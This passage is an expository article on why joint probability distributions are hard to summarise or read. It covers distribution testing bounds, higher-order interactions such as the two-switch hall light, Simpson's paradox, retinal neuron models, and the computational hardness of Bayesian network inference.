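Another possible summary lists the most likely value of each variable, considered separately. For the machine with independent parts, this again gives "all working". For other distributions, it can give a configuration that is very improbable or even impossible.

Suppose a train is cancelled with probability 0.4, in which case it has no platform. Otherwise, it leaves from platform 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

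| | No platform | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Runs | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The train probably runs, and the most likely entry for the platform is "none". Combining these two values gives a train that leaves from no platform, which has probability 0. The most probable configuration is "cancelled, no platform", although the train is more likely to run than not.

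Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately gets the most variables right on average. In this example, it always gets exactly one of the two right. Choosing the most probable configuration gives the best chance of getting every variable right. Here, it gets both right 40% of the time and neither right the rest of the time.

The sprinkler network has the same problem, even with only five variables. The sprinkler is probably off (0.75), it probably isn't raining (0.65), and the pavement is probably wet (0.508) but not slippery (0.62). The probability that all four are true on the same night, which would leave the pavement wet with no source of water, is 0.0027. In the most probable configuration, a summer night with the sprinkler off and no rain, the pavement is dry.

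### A pile of samples

Instead of choosing a single case, a reader could draw random samples from the model. Each sample is a complete case that gives a value for every named variable. A few dozen samples from the machine would give a fair idea of how many parts tend to fail, but it is less clear how much of the whole distribution they would reveal.

Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many samples it takes to decide whether an unknown distribution has some property or is far from having it. Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, measures "far" by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of a "yes" answer to any yes-or-no question about a configuration. A distribution is ε-far from having a property if its distance from every distribution with that property is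 greater than a chosen number ε. A test must be correct with high probability, often set at 2/3, both when the property holds and when the distribution is ε-far from having it.

The standard example is the uniform distribution, which makes all 2ⁿ configurations equally probable. A second distribution makes a randomly chosen half of them equally probable and rules out the rest. The distance between the two is 0.5, because a sample from the second always falls in the chosen half, while a sample from the uniform distribution falls there half the time.

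A tester who doesn't know which half of the configurations the rival distribution covers learns nothing from samples that are all different, because both distributions produce random-looking samples. Only repeats are informative, because they are twice as common under the rival. Any two samples from the uniform distribution match with probability 1/2ⁿ, and m samples form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so repeats start to appear when m is around 2^(n/2). This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. For 37 variables, 2^(n/2) is about 370,000, and for 64 it is about 4.3 billion. With that many samples, the expected number of matching pairs is only 0.5 for the uniform distribution and 1 for the rival, so a reliable test needs several times as many.

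*A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* proves that about √k/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to tell a uniform distribution over k configurations from one at least ε away. Paninski, who wrote the paper, calls this number somewhat surprising because it is so low. His test counts the configurations that turn up exactly once, since a low count means many coincidences. Learning the whole distribution to within ε takes about k/ε² samples, according to Canonne. For 64 variables, that means quintillions of samples instead of billions. Deciding whether two unknown distributions are the same falls in between. It takes about k^(2/3) samples when ε is not small, or 7 trillion for 64 variables, according to *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026).

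These are worst-case figures, and few real systems resemble a distribution confined to a randomly chosen half of the combinations. Still, the figures show that a person who has read a thousand samples from 64 well-named variables cannot rule out such a distribution. It barely changes the frequencies of single variables or pairs.

### Cheaper tests and what they assume

Testers can use fewer samples if they assume something about the distribution or get better access to it. A distribution is monotone if changing any variable from false to true never makes a configuration less probable. It is unate if, for each variable, changing it in one direction never makes a configuration less probable, but that direction may differ between variables and the tester doesn't know it. Subcube conditioning lets the tester fix some variables at chosen values and draw a random sample of the rest. *Testing Unate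 Distributions* (Lee, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) established how the number of samples needed grows with the number of variables in the unate case and compared it with the other cases. The table ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, so its last column shows only relative scale.

| What the tester may assume or do | Growth in samples needed to test uniformity | At n = 64 |
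|---|---|---|
| No assumption, ordinary samples | 2^(n/2) | 4.3 billion |
| Unate, ordinary samples | n^(3/2) | 512 |
| Monotone, ordinary samples | n | 64 |
| No assumption, subcube conditioning | √n | 8 |

In a monotone distribution, the direction in which each variable would lean is known in advance, so many small leanings can add up to a detectable one. When the directions are unknown, the leanings can cancel. Learning every direction first would take more than n^(3/2) samples. The test by Lee and colleagues works with rough guesses of the directions, because in a unate distribution the errors in those guesses are only weakly related to each other.

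The random half shows why conditioning is powerful. Suppose a tester takes one sample, fixes 63 of its 64 variables and requests the last one ten times. Under the uniform distribution, it comes out true about half the time. Under the random half, there is an even chance that the neighbouring configuration is impossible, in which case the last variable takes the same value all ten times. Repeating this from a few starting points distinguishes the two distributions. Subtler departures from uniformity are harder to detect. Chakrabarty, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning*, showed that about √n requests are necessary even if the tester knows that the distribution is monotone. If the tester may name any two configurations and request a sample from just those two, the number of requests needed no longer depends on the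 number of variables, as *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (2024) notes.

Such access is rare outside a computer. A hospital can't supply, on request, a random patient who matches a given one in 36 of 37 respects. A model sometimes can, if the necessary calculation is feasible. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention sample-generating software as a practical application of these tests.

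The assumption closest to the models in this field is that the distribution comes from a Bayesian network in which no variable has more than d parents. Under this assumption, about n × 2ᵈ/ε² samples are enough to learn the whole distribution, up to logarithmic factors, so learning even large networks is feasible. But *Near-Optimal Degree Testing for Bayes Nets* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking the assumption from samples takes about 2^(n/2)/ε² samples. For 37 variables and three parents, the factor in front of 1/ε² is 296 for learning under the assumption and about 370,000 for checking it. Anyone who relies on the smaller figure needs some other reason to believe the assumption, such as knowledge of physiology.

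Knowing the graph also matters. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) shows that when the graph is unknown, testing for uniformity is as hard as learning the distribution, even if the graph is a tree. Canonne and colleagues' test for comparing two networks doesn't assume that both have the same graph, but it still needs a limit on the number of parents. Without a limit, a network can represent any distribution, so comparing two of them again takes about k^(2/3) samples, which is 2^(2n/3) for n binary variables.

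### Whether anyone needs the whole table

Someone who settles on a few questions in advance doesn't need all 137 billion numbers. A doctor may want only the probability of a few diseases given a patient's symptoms, and an engineer may want only the chance that a machine stops. About 9,600 samples are enough to estimate the probability of one event to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many variables the model has.

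The objection holds even for a long list of questions. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so by a standard bound about 88,000 samples are enough to answer a million questions at once to the same accuracy. Learning a whole distribution takes many more samples because total variation distance covers every possible yes-or-no question. There are 2^k of those for k configurations, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the size of the full table.

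Questions about unusual cases are harder. Suppose a patient has five findings, each of which occurs independently in one patient in twenty. Only one patient in 3.2 million has all five, so a set of 88,000 samples will probably contain no such patient. A doctor with the model could instead calculate the answer from its tables, if the calculation is feasible, but would first have to know to ask about this combination.

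As variables are added, the number of possible questions soon becomes too large for anyone to go through. The sprinkler network allows 405 questions about one variable given what is known about the other four. With 37 binary variables, there are 5.6 × 10¹⁸ such questions. Champion and Elkan observe that finding the right question in a large network can be as hard as answering it. They give the example of someone who uses a model of a system with many components and wants to know which failure probabilities depend on things like air temperature.

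The objection is therefore weakest when people use a model to find problems they have not thought of. Suppose some unknown group of the machine's 100 parts tends to fail together. If the group has five parts, a computer can check all 75,287,520 possibilities against the samples. If it has fifty, there are about 10²⁹ possibilities, too many to check one by one. The engineers then have to decide beforehand which kinds of group to look for, and the parts' names will help only if they reveal something that the parts that fail together have in common.

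## Interactions that no pair of variables reveals

Engineers who can't check every group of parts could start with pairs, though some dependences don't appear in any pair's joint table. Thirty-seven variables form only 666 pairs, so someone who spent a minute on each table would finish in about eleven hours.

### A hall light with two switches

Suppose two switches, one at each end of a hall, control a single lamp. Each switch is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other, and the lamp is on exactly when the two differ. Only four of the eight configurations of the switches and lamp are possible.

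| Left switch | Right switch | Lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | 0.25 |
| Down | Up | On | 0.25 |
| Up | Down | On | 0.25 |
| Up | Up | Off | 0.25 |

The lamp is on half the time when the left switch is up and half the time when it is down, so the left switch alone carries no information about the lamp. The same is true of the right switch and the lamp, and of the two switches. The table for each pair has 0.25 in all four cells, as it would for three unrelated coin flips. Yet any two of the variables determine the third.

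The total dependence among a set of variables is their multi-information, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the joint distribution. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) uses the same rule, exclusive-or, as an example of a dependence that no pairwise measure can detect.

The three labels are very clear, and many readers will guess the rule because they have lived with such a light. But an electrician could also wire the lamp to come on when the switches agree, without changing the labels or any of the pair tables.

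### The log-linear expansion

An exact definition of an interaction starts from the logarithm of the joint probability. Nakahara and Amari (2002), in *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes*, code each variable as 0 or 1 and expand this logarithm into one term for each group of variables. For three variables, the expansion is:

log P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₁₂x₁x₂ + θ₁₃x₁x₃ + θ₂₃x₂x₃ + θ₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃ − ψ

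The product x₁x₂ is 1 only when both variables are 1, so θ₁₂ contributes only to those configurations. The constant ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p₁₁₀ stands for the probability that the first two variables are 1 and the last is 0, the coefficients are:

- θ₁ = log (p₁₀₀ / p₀₀₀)
- θ₁₂ = log (p₁₁₀ p₀₀₀ / p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀)
- θ₁₂₃ = log (p₁₁₁ p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀ p₀₀₁ / p₁₁₀ p₁₀₁ p₀₁₁ p₀₀₀)

Swapping the variables gives the remaining coefficients. θ₁₂ measures how strongly x₁ and x₂ are associated when x₃ is 0, and θ₁₂₃ measures how much this association changes when x₃ is 1.

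For n variables, the expansion has 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, as many as the free numbers in the joint table. It is therefore exact, and it is shorter than the table only if many coefficients are zero. A coefficient attached to k variables is an interaction of order k. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines the order of a whole distribution as the smallest k for which its log-probability is a sum of functions of at most k variables each. Independent variables have order one. A distribution has order three or more if no combination of pairwise terms can reproduce it.

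The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the expansion requires every configuration to be possible. Suppose the lamp breaks its rule 2% of the time. The four configurations in the table then have probability 0.245 each, the other four have 0.005 each, and every pair of variables is still exactly independent. If we code "up" and "on" as 1 and use natural logarithms, each single coefficient is −3.89, each pair coefficient is 7.78, and the triple coefficient is −15.57.

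The pair coefficients are large even though the pairs are independent. A large θ₁₂ means that the two switches nearly always match while the lamp is off, not that they do so overall. Nakahara and Amari warn that pair coefficients do not directly measure pair correlations unless the triple coefficient is zero. The coefficients also depend on the coding. With −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the single and pair coefficients are all zero and only the triple coefficient remains, but the order is three with either coding.

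Rewiring the lamp to come on when the switches agree changes the triple coefficient from −15.57 to +15.57 but does not change the multi-information. In *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, Jansma (2022) found that interactions of this kind identify all six two-input logic gates, which mutual information does not.

The sprinkler network also has order three. The coefficient for sprinkler, rain and wet pavement is −4.39, because either source of water nearly always wets the pavement alone, so adding the other makes little difference. An interaction of order three isn't always hard to notice. Here, the pair tables already show that each source goes with a wet pavement. The hall light is an extreme case in which the pairs contain none of the dependence.

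### Parity and the number of groups

The hall light is the smallest case of a parity rule, in which n − 1 variables are independent fair coin flips and one more is set so that the total number of ones is even. With 37 variables, any 36 behave exactly like independent fair coin flips, but together they determine the remaining one. A test of independence therefore cannot detect the rule unless it includes all 37 variables.

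A person who suspects the rule can check it easily. If the variables were 37 independent fair coins, the chance of ten even totals in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Finding the rule is much harder without knowing which variables it covers, since it might involve only some of the 37.

| Size of group | Groups among 37 variables | Time at one minute per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 666 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 7,770 | 5.4 days |
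| 4 | 66,045 | 46 days |
| 5 | 435,897 | 303 days |
| 18 | 17,672,631,900 | about 33,600 years |

A computer can find an exact parity rule much faster by treating each sample as a linear equation, but someone must first decide to look for parity rules. For interactions in general, Pérez-Reche notes that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables involved. In experiments, people could interpret interactions among only a few variables at once.

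### Interactions that come from a missing variable

The order of a distribution depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose three parts of a machine share a power supply that is out 10% of the time. Each part fails with probability 0.01 when the power is on and 0.99 when it is out, independently of the other parts. In a model with all four variables, each part interacts only with the power supply, so the order is two. If the modeller leaves out the power supply, the three parts have a triple interaction with a coefficient of 4.1.

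Adding a variable can remove an interaction in the same way. A modeller of the hall light could add a variable called "positions of both switches", with four possible values. Each of the other variables then depends only on this one, so all the interactions are pairwise. But the reader still has to learn what each of the four values means for the lamp, which amounts to learning the original rule. Pérez-Reche notes more generally that auxiliary variables can remove higher-order terms while moving their complexity elsewhere in the model.

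### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

The dependence shown in a table of two variables can also reverse when a third variable is included. Doctors compared kidney stone treatment A, which included open surgery, with treatment B, which included closed procedures. The table gives the number of successes.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
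| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B for small stones and for large stones, but worse overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because large stones are harder to treat and doctors used A mostly for them. Of the patients who received A, 75% had large stones, compared with 23% of those who received B.

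All the numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. The bottom row is the right one for predicting a study patient's outcome when only the treatment is known. In that row, success is less likely after A because patients given A more often had large stones. For a patient who knows the stone's size and is choosing a treatment, the right row is the one for that size, and the rows for both sizes favour A.

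A patient who doesn't know the stone's size can average the two upper rows, weighting them by the number of stones of each size in the study (357 small and 343 large). This gives 83% for A and 78% for B, the reverse of the bottom row. The calculation assumes that only stone size influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome.

The label "stone size" is useful because readers know that a stone had its size before treatment. If the same numbers described something the treatment affects, such as a later complication, splitting the patients by it could lead to the wrong advice.

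The reversal doesn't require a triple interaction. A still does better for both sizes in a model that matches all three pair tables (treatment and size, size and outcome, treatment and outcome) and has no triple term. The mistake comes from reading one pair table without the other two. With 37 variables, the association in each of the 666 pairs could reverse when a reader takes one of the other 35 variables into account, so there are 23,310 cases to check.

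### Evidence that pairs can be enough

The hall light is an artificial example, and real systems may contain few dependences like it. The best-known evidence comes from the retina. For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells in a salamander retina responding to films of natural scenes. Ganglion cells are the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The researchers divided time into 20-millisecond windows and gave each cell a 1 if it fired in a window and a 0 if it didn't.

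Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, with 90% of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet treating the cells as independent fails badly for the whole group. Ten of the 40 cells fired together several times a minute, which would happen only once every three weeks if the cells were independent.

Schneidman and colleagues then used a pairwise maximum-entropy model, which is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation. It therefore adds no structure beyond what those measurements require, and its log-linear expansion has no terms for groups of three or more cells. For ten cells, the model needs 55 numbers (10 for single cells and 45 for pairs), compared with 1,023 for the full table.

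Across 250 groups of ten cells, the pairwise model captured about 90% of the multi-information, whereas a pairwise model of the hall light would capture none. Distinguishing the model from the real cells would typically take thousands of independent samples, about a hundred times as many as for the independent model. In cultured cortical neurons, the pairwise model captured over 95% of the multi-information. Schneidman and colleagues concluded that pairwise interactions can be enough for a nearly complete model of a network.

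### Why ten cells are too few

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008) argued in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* that we can infer little about larger groups from such results. If each cell rarely fires, two cells seldom fire in the same window, and three do so even less often. In a small group, windows with three active cells are too rare to affect the fit much, however those cells interact.

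They measured the misfit as the share of the multi-information that the pairwise model misses, which is about 10% in the salamander groups. They showed that for small groups of N cells, this share grows in proportion to N − 2, whatever the true distribution is. An experimenter who sees a small misfit grow in this way therefore can't tell whether it will level off or keep growing in larger groups.

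The pattern starts to break down when the group is large enough for an average window to contain about one active cell. The groups of ten cells from the salamander averaged about 0.35 active cells per window, so the breakdown would start at around 29 cells. Shorter windows contain fewer spikes, which makes the pairwise model look better, but neighbouring windows then depend strongly on one another, and the model ignores that dependence.

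Pairwise models can also fit well outside this regime. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) argues that they approximate many strongly coupled systems well, including random, non-biological networks. A good fit is useful in either case but is weak evidence about how the system works. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) concludes that neither sparse activity with weak coupling nor strong correlation rules out higher-order interactions in how a neuron responds to its inputs.

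### What larger recordings found

Later recordings went past the crossover. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (2014), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues studied up to 120 cells in the salamander retina. For groups of 40 or more, they had to add a term to the pairwise model for how many cells fire at once. The preprint, *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), reports that the pairwise model ranked triples of cells correctly by strength of correlation but made systematic errors in the strengths. The added term removed most of these errors, although it contains no information about which cells fire together. The preprint suggests that unrecorded cells may cause some of the remaining errors, as the missing power supply did in the machine.

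Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011), in *Sparse low-order interaction network*, also found that pairwise interactions were not enough to describe the activity of about 100 retinal cells responding to natural scenes, but that a sparse set of low-order interactions was. However, *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) still describes pairwise models as extremely successful for many populations of about 100 neurons.

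Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, fitted models with and without triple terms to groups of up to 20 retinal cells and compared them on data not used for fitting. The triple terms improved predictions at every group size. In salamanders, they made the new patterns about 0.2% more probable per window with eight cells and 3% with twenty. The gains were similar in marmosets, which are small monkeys. When the stimulus was random flicker instead of natural films, the gain was at most 0.1%.

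These gains are modest, and they don't always come from a short list of triples. Hegade also compared the models' specific heat, a statistic that depends on how much the information content varies between configurations. For 18 salamander cells, including all 816 triples lowered the peak in specific heat, but including only the 108 with the strongest correlations had almost no effect. In the marmoset, a similar selection reproduced the effect of the full set. The salamander result can still be summarized more simply, because a pairwise model that also matches how often each number of cells fires together reproduced the whole change without triple terms.

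Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki (2026), in *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain*, examined 2,271 groups of 30 neurons from 39 regions of the mouse brain. For each group, they added up the three-way correlations of all the triples and compared the total with the prediction of a pairwise model. The total was lower than predicted in 87% of the groups. The typical total for a region was lower than predicted in 37 of the 39 regions, and the difference was significant in ten of them after correction for multiple tests.

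Morales and colleagues then added to the pairwise model a single parameter that introduces interactions of every order. The pairwise model had predicted too many moments when many neurons fire together. The new model reduced this excess, but in two of the five regions they examined closely, it made the most extreme of these moments too rare. Higher-order interactions can thus have a short summary if they follow a common pattern, although the pairs can't always reveal a short summary, as the hall light example shows.

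### When a low-order summary is safe

A table of pairs is a safe basis for answering questions about two variables, even when nothing else is known. It is also safe for questions about larger groups if there is an independent reason to think that the higher interactions are absent or too weak to matter. Roudi and colleagues showed that rare events are one such reason in a small group, but this result should not be extended to a larger one. Another such reason is that connections are local. Roudi and colleagues considered one retinal study a better basis for extrapolation because a model with interactions only between adjacent cells fitted its data well.

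A summary can also be good on average but poor for the cases that matter most. Measures such as multi-information give little weight to improbable configurations. But Morales and colleagues point out that models with the same pairwise statistics can predict very different probabilities for rare collective events, such as many parts failing at once.

The most direct check is to fit a pairwise model and compare its predictions with statistics not used in the fit. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) does this for groups of 100 cells in the mouse hippocampus. It compares the predicted and actual probabilities that a given number of cells are active together, does the same for the correlations among triples of cells, and checks whether the errors exceed the measurement uncertainty. Roudi and colleagues recommend repeating the fit for groups of increasing size and plotting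 the misfit.

A model with triple terms can also seem better just because its extra coefficients fit the noise in the data. Hegade measured this effect by generating artificial data from the pairwise model, which has no triple interactions, and refitting both models to it. For a single triple, Nakahara and Amari give a statistical test of whether θ₁₂₃ differs from zero.

These checks can still miss an interaction. Suppose a parity rule covers 18 of 37 variables and the others are fair coins. Every pair and triple matches the pairwise model exactly. The number of true variables has almost the same distribution as it would for 37 fair coins, with a total variation distance of about two in a million. But the distance between the joint distributions is 0.5. Only testing the right 18 variables together, or searching specifically for parity rules, would reveal the difference.

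A Bayesian network's structure limits the order of its interactions, so a reader doesn't have to guess the maximum from samples. The log-probability is a sum of one term per table, and each term involves only a variable and its parents. If no variable has more than three parents, the network has no interaction above order four. But this limit applies only to the distribution over all the variables. A reader who asks about only some of them has to sum over the rest, which can create interactions of a higher order than any in the original tables, as with the machine's power supply.

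## Why readable local tables do not reveal their joint consequences

A reader can check every table in a Bayesian network, agree with every number, and still not know what the tables imply together. This can happen with only three variables. Suppose a machine's warning light comes on exactly when the belt is worn, the oil is low, or both. Each fault has probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each fault's table needs only one number, and the four rows of the light's table just restate the rule.

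### Explaining away in numbers

Both faults are present with probability 0.01, and each is present alone with probability 0.09, so the light is on with probability 0.19. The belt is worn with probability 0.10, and the light is always on when it is, so the probability of a worn belt given the light is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. If a mechanic then finds that the oil is low, the probability of a worn belt falls back to 0.10, because low oil turns the light on whatever the state of the belt. If the oil is fine, the probability of a worn belt rises to 1.

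The faults are independent, but they become dependent once we see that the light is on. None of the three tables contains 0.53, and the belt's table doesn't include oil. Changing a distant part of the model can also change the answer. If ten such faults could turn on the light instead of two, seeing it on would raise the probability of a worn belt only to 0.15, even though the belt's table would be the same.

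Even the direction of the change depends on all four rows of the light's table. Two independent causes compete to explain an effect if

P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only).

If the left side is larger, finding one cause makes the other more probable once the effect has been observed. Suppose the light comes on with probability 0.9 when both faults are present, 0.1 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Seeing the light raises the probability of a worn belt from 0.10 to 0.27, and finding low oil raises it again, to 0.50. The variables have the same labels as before. People often misjudge such changes even with three variables, and larger networks contain many overlapping cases.

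### Which paths carry information

A rule called d-separation uses only the graph to show which variables can affect each other's probabilities. Applying it means tracing every path between two variables, regardless of arrow direction, and checking each variable in the middle of the path. The path's arrows at each of these variables form one of three patterns, all of which occur in the garden network.

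| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet → slippery | open | blocked |
| Common cause | sprinkler ← season → rain | open | blocked |
| Common effect | sprinkler → wet ← rain | blocked | open |

Observing a consequence of the common effect, such as slipperiness, also opens the path. A longer path is blocked if any of its middle variables blocks it. When every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what has been observed, whatever numbers the tables contain.

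Two paths connect sprinkler and rain, one through the season and one through the wet pavement. Knowing the season blocks the first, and the second is blocked as long as nobody has observed the pavement, so sprinkler and rain are independent within each season. Observing that the pavement is wet or slippery opens the second path, which is why rain could then explain away the sprinkler on a summer night.

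Di Guardia and colleagues give a short proof of this rule using only diagrams. But in *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020), a paper on explaining causal graphs with text, Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues write that people find such graphs difficult to interpret despite rules like this. One reason is the number of paths. In a ten-by-ten grid of variables, about 41 quintillion paths connect two opposite corners without visiting any variable twice. The Bayes Ball algorithm gets the same answer without listing the paths, so a computer can find it almost instantly.

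However, the answer is only a yes or no. An open path means that two variables may be dependent, and for most choices of numbers they are. The tables determine the strength and direction of the dependence. Occasionally the numbers cancel and the variables are independent, as when the two sides of the inequality for the warning light are equal.

### Eliminating one variable at a time

Answering a question about probability from local tables means summing over every variable that the question doesn't mention. Suppose frost can burst a pipe, a burst pipe can flood a cellar, and a flooded cellar can cut the power. Finding the probability of a power cut given frost then requires summing over whether the pipe bursts and whether the cellar floods.

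| Event | Cause present | Cause absent |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.20 (no cause in the model) | |
| Pipe bursts | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cellar floods | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Power fails | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The direct way to find the probability of a power failure is to add up the eight configurations in which the power fails, each of which is a product of four numbers. Variable elimination avoids most of this work by summing over one variable at a time and keeping only the result:

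1. Eliminate frost. The pipe bursts with probability 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10.
2. Eliminate the pipe. The cellar floods with probability 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15.
3. Eliminate the cellar. The power fails with probability 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.092.

Elimination works because ab + ac = a(b + c). The table for the power supply doesn't involve frost, so we can move it outside the sum over frost. For a chain of 37 binary variables, the direct method adds up 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) products. Elimination needs 36 steps of four multiplications each.

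The same method works backwards. Starting from the power failure and eliminating the cellar and then the pipe gives a failure probability of 0.14 with frost and 0.08 without. The probability of frost given a power failure is therefore 0.20 × 0.14/0.092, or about 0.30. A reader who knows that a flooded cellar makes a power failure 25 times as likely might have expected frost to matter more. A person can learn a shortcut that works on any binary chain, which is to multiply the gaps between the two columns of each table. Here, frost raises the probability of a power failure by 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.06.

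### Treewidth

The order in which variables are eliminated can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose a disease has twenty symptoms that are independent of each other given the disease. Eliminating a symptom involves only that symptom and the disease, so the tables stay small. Eliminating the disease first leaves the symptoms dependent on each other, which requires a single table over all twenty, with 2²⁰, or about a million, entries.

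Treewidth measures how large the tables must get even with the best elimination order. For a Bayesian network, it is calculated on the graph made by linking every pair of variables that share a child and then ignoring the directions of the arrows. Eliminating a variable removes it from this graph and links all its remaining neighbours to each other. For each order, we record the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated. The treewidth is the smallest of these numbers over all possible orders. If it is w and the variables are binary, elimination has to build a table with 2ʷ entries.

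A chain has treewidth 1, because eliminating its variables from one end never involves more than one neighbour at a time. In a square grid, each variable is linked to the ones above, below, left and right of it. Eliminating the grid row by row creates a table over as many variables as there are in a row, with an entry for every combination of their values, and no other order avoids a table over that many variables.

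| Graph | Variables | Links | Treewidth | Entries in the largest new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 180 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 900 | 1,740 | 30 | 1.1 billion |
| 50 × 50 grid | 2,500 | 4,900 | 50 | 1.1 quadrillion |

The ten-by-ten grid has fewer than twice as many links as the chain, and no variable in it has more than four neighbours, so its local structure looks about as simple. A laptop can do the calculation in a fraction of a second, but a person would have to work out up to about 100,000 intermediate numbers and keep track of a thousand at a time. The larger grids have equally simple local structure, but fifty rows are too many even for a laptop.

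*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) notes that every known exact inference algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth, and that networks with very high treewidth are usually the hardest for approximate methods too. It therefore recommends restricting treewidth when learning a network from data, and cites evidence that the restriction does little harm on real data sets. Finding the best network under that restriction is also hard, except when the treewidth is limited to 1.

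Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, proved that when treewidth is large, no other feature of a graph, such as being drawable without crossing lines, can make inference easy. The proof is for binary variables and relies on a standard assumption about computation and a statement about grids inside graphs that was unproved at the time. The result applies when the numbers in the local tables can take any values, so particular values can still make inference easy, as in a grid of any treewidth whose links are all too weak to matter.

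### What complexity theorists have proved

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty. Suppose four guests each toss a coin to decide whether to come to dinner, and the host has two conditions. The first holds if Ana comes, Ben stays away or Carla comes. The second holds if Ana comes or David stays away. A Bayesian network has a variable for each guest, one for each condition, and one called "host satisfied", which is true if both conditions hold. Eleven of the sixteen possible guest lists satisfy the host, so that variable is true with probability 11/16.

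With more guests and conditions, this becomes the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of such conditions. Satisfiability is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for satisfiability exists, but nobody has proved it.

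The probability of "host satisfied" is above zero exactly when some guest list meets all the conditions. Anyone who could calculate this probability quickly in every network could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially the reason for Gregory Cooper's 1990 result that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Size here means the total size of the tables. Splitting large conditions into small ones keeps every table in the dinner network short, so each can be as readable as "true if Ana comes or David stays away".

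Anyone who can calculate the probability exactly can also count the guest lists that satisfy the host. Counting solutions is the typical problem of a class called #P, which researchers believe to be much harder than NP. Roth proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996) that counting is intractable even for very restricted kinds of conditions. One kind allows no negation, so every condition has the form "Ana comes or Ben comes". Finding one acceptable guest list is then trivial, because inviting everybody works, but counting the acceptable lists is still intractable. For most of the restricted kinds Roth studied, even approximating the count is intractable.

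In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that two kinds of approximation to a conditional probability p are NP-hard to find, as Huggins reports. An absolute approximation must lie within a chosen error ε of p, and a relative one must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Randomized algorithms that occasionally fail can't find either kind quickly, unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* adds that the absolute version is hard for any error below 0.5. Answering 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5.

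The earlier estimate from 9,600 samples doesn't contradict this, because that question involved no observation. With fifty guests and only one acceptable list, about one sample in a quadrillion would match the observation that the host is satisfied.

Finding the single most probable configuration can also be very hard, and that configuration may still represent the distribution badly. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks whose description grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

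### One network, one reader

These are all worst-case results about networks of unlimited size, so they don't show that any particular network is hard. A computer can answer any question about the sprinkler network immediately, and a large network with low treewidth is nearly as easy.

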